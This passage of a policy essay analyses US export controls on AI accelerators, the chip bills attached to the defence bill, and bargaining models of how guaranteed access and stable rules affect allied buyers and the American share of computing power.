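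CNAS would favour consortia with local partners, but the November rule exempts only companies with American headquarters or parent companies. A Malaysian partner that owned and ran its own chips would probably still need a licence, even if it joined a consortium that the Commerce Department supported.

### The bills before Congress

Congress can bind BIS more firmly than BIS can bind itself, but the bills closest to passing would mainly make restrictions on China more durable. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three of these bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Politico reported that this was his first public sign of support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*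 (2026). None of the three bills was law by 4 December, and leaders expected to release the text of the defence package within days.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class accelerators, such as Nvidia's B200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips shipped abroad, directly affecting buyers in allied countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened its servicing ban so that companies such as ASML could apply for US permission to service restricted machines in China.

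The House version of the AI Overwatch Act, introduced in December 2025, has other provisions that may not survive in the final bill. Its published text defines total processing performance as the export control list did on 15 December 2025, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could not change the law's effect by redefining the measure. According to Digital Policy Alert, the bill would also cancel existing authorisations, which shows that a statute can end permissions as abruptly as an agency can. The bill covers Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, including in allied countries.

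The House bill would also exempt "trusted" American companies that met security and audit requirements and kept ownership and control of their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* says the likely result is that American companies would own the processors and export AI capability to allies as a service. This could give a Polish business that only wants to rent computing power fairly durable access. It would not help a Polish company that wanted to own a data centre, and it could make it harder for Poland's government to build sovereign compute.

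Another bill, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, is more favourable to foreign buyers. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6996*, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a programme for consortia selling American AI infrastructure to allies and partners. Representative Randy Fine offered it as an amendment to another bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would make it US policy to "drive adoption" of American AI technology by allies and partners. If Congress enacted this policy, it could outlast a change of president, but it would not give any particular buyer a right to chips.

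Legislation usually gives investors more warning than a BIS rule. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the move to put three export control measures into the defence bill in July, almost five months before Scott's approval. Investors still could not be sure of the outcome. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

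The choice of bill also affects how long the rules are likely to last. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so using it is a reliable way to enact chip controls, but it also gives Congress a chance to change them every year. The ban on China sales has a minimum period of 18 months, which is less time than many data centres take to build. A developer that started work in January 2027 might finish after that period had ended.

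Clear limits on China could still help allies indirectly. If the law settled which Chinese customers an operator could serve, lenders would know which contracts to avoid. Location tracking could also let BIS punish the company whose chips had disappeared instead of requiring everyone in its country to get a licence. Faisal reports that Nvidia has already told smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for US audits. Some foreign governments will see this tracking as another way for Americans to watch them, so they would accept it more readily in return for guaranteed supply.

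### Why a dominant supplier may gain from limits on itself

Clayton and colleagues show how the United States can gain bargaining power by making such guarantees. In their model, a dominant country that can demand anything drives other countries away and then has no power over them. It does better if it can commit to taking only a small share of what its customers gain.

In the earlier example, American chips are worth $3 billion a year to a country and its own alternative is worth $1 billion, so the United States can demand up to $2 billion a year. The alternative would improve if more local companies used it, and might be worth $1.2 billion a year if they all did. Meeting the full demand would leave the country with only $1 billion a year, so a government that expects it should ban American chips in advance, and the United States would get nothing.

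If the United States could reliably limit its demands to 10% of the chips' value, it would receive $300 million a year and the country would keep $2.7 billion, so both would gain. In this example, the country would stay for any demand below 60%. Countries in the model still discourage their companies from using the dominant supplier, because they expect some demands, but they no longer cut themselves off.

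Clayton and colleagues use this result to explain why powerful countries set up international organisations, since a rule that restrains only the dominant country can still benefit it. In *Comment*, a response to related work by the same economists, Frieden (2026) similarly describes American-led institutions after the Second World War as devices that kept the United States from exploiting its position too much. He also warns that such a network can unravel faster and faster.

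The model assumes that the dominant country can keep its promise, which is the hardest part in practice. But it suggests that the United States could promise not to make chip licences depend on tariffs, purchases or investment in America. This would not weaken US security, and the United States could still insist on checks against smuggling. Investment conditions, such as those officials considered for the March 2026 draft, make it harder for an ally to believe that the controls are about security.

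### The case for keeping buyers uncertain

American officials could argue that these guarantees would give away leverage. The UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China because it wanted chips that Washington could refuse to sell. Alexander Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, told Tom's Hardware that US policy was now about making other countries dependent on American technology. A threat to withdraw that technology is most useful if the United States remains free to carry it out.

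A threat to cut off access gives a country a reason to cooperate only if cooperating makes the cutoff less likely. Suppose losing access would cost a country $1 billion, and removing its Chinese tenants would cost $100 million a year. If removing them lowered the yearly chance of losing access from 30% to 5%, it would be worth $250 million a year, and the country should do it. If the rules were so unpredictable that the chance fell only to 25%, removing them would be worth just $50 million a year, and the country should keep them. Unpredictable rules weaken the threat because countries that comply may still lose access.

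Chris McGuire argues that the alternative to American chips is no chips, and this is harder to answer. Nvidia alone has 81% of the world market for data-centre chips by revenue, according to the research firm IDC. Chinese suppliers may be unreliable too. CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could affect open-weight models. For the next few years, buyers of large numbers of accelerators will probably stay with American suppliers even if the rules remain erratic, so the United States may lose few sales.

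The United States could lose some of its influence even over buyers who cannot switch suppliers. They can build less, build later or rent from an American company. They can also pay for small alternatives, which may be enough to remove much of a dominant supplier's power. Such efforts can be slow to show results, as they were with photoresist and rare earths, so an administration that sees no reaction within a year or two could easily conclude that its unpredictability does no harm.

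Stable rules also make evasion easier to plan. After the first controls in 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just within the limits. McGuire says the diversion of chips through other countries is "real and it's big", and that the industry is not policing itself. He thinks it will soon seem absurd that advanced chips could go to most countries without the US government knowing where they were. A long guarantee to a careless operator could protect the deployments that BIS most wants to stop.

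This is a good argument against freezing the technical limits or promising anyone unconditional access, but a weaker one against protecting an honest operator's existing site. BIS could make a site's rights predictable without making inspections predictable, just as a tax authority publishes its rates but not the names of those it will audit. It could also tighten limits on new sales as soon as a chip designer found a way around them.

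The rules need an exception for emergencies. BIS could keep the power to suspend even a protected operator for, say, 60 days, after which it would have to show evidence to a court or an independent panel that could see secret intelligence. The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so a 60-day limit would have given officials enough time in that case. Some cases would take longer, and a panel might make the wrong decision. But an investor can estimate the cost of a two-month interruption much more easily than the cost of a ban with no end date.

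Nobody can calculate exactly how much protection would be best. Its value to investors can be measured in principle, and in the $10 billion example four years of protection is worth about $120 million a year. But Frieden points out that a government's geopolitical goals may be impossible to know, let alone weigh against money. Officials will not agree to protection for the sake of $120 million a year if they think one protected site in Johor could give China a decisive military advantage. Protection makes most sense where inspections can keep that risk low.

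### Security conditions apply only to buyers

Export rules also give the United States a way to govern AI abroad. They can require operators to check who their customers are, report where their chips go and keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power. McGuire said the Diffusion Rule mainly aimed to keep as much of the world's AI computing power as possible in data centres that the United States trusted. Such requirements depend on the sale of American technology, so a government that fills a data centre with Huawei chips does not have to meet them.

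A milder condition that more operators accept may prevent more misuse than a strict one. Suppose strict but unstable rules would stop 90% of misuse at sites with American chips, while milder, durable rules would stop 80%. If the unstable rules reduced the American share of computing power from 95% to 80%, they would stop 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all misuse. The durable rules would keep that share at 95% and stop 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. The real difference could be larger, because people who want to avoid the rules would be the first to move to sites outside them.

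The American share would have to fall a long way before this outweighed the benefits of strict rules. If it fell to 90%, strict rules would still prevent 81% of misuse, compared with 76% under looser rules, as long as misuse was spread evenly. For training the most advanced models, the American share outside China is likely to stay close to 100% for some years, because Huawei can supply so few chips. The United States can therefore impose strict conditions on the largest sites, where it has the most reason to, with little risk of losing share.

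It has less control over smaller systems and over models. A customer needs only a few dozen accelerators to replace a hosted American model with an open-weight one, and then the American developer's safeguards and monitoring no longer apply.

The United States would lose information as well as control. Under the November rule, exporters must report what they send to American companies in the five listed countries, and location tracking would add detail. Neither would cover a data centre with Chinese chips. If that site trained a dangerous model, or thieves stole one from its operator, US officials would have to find out from spies or the host government, which might be less willing to help if it had lost a data centre because of an American rule.
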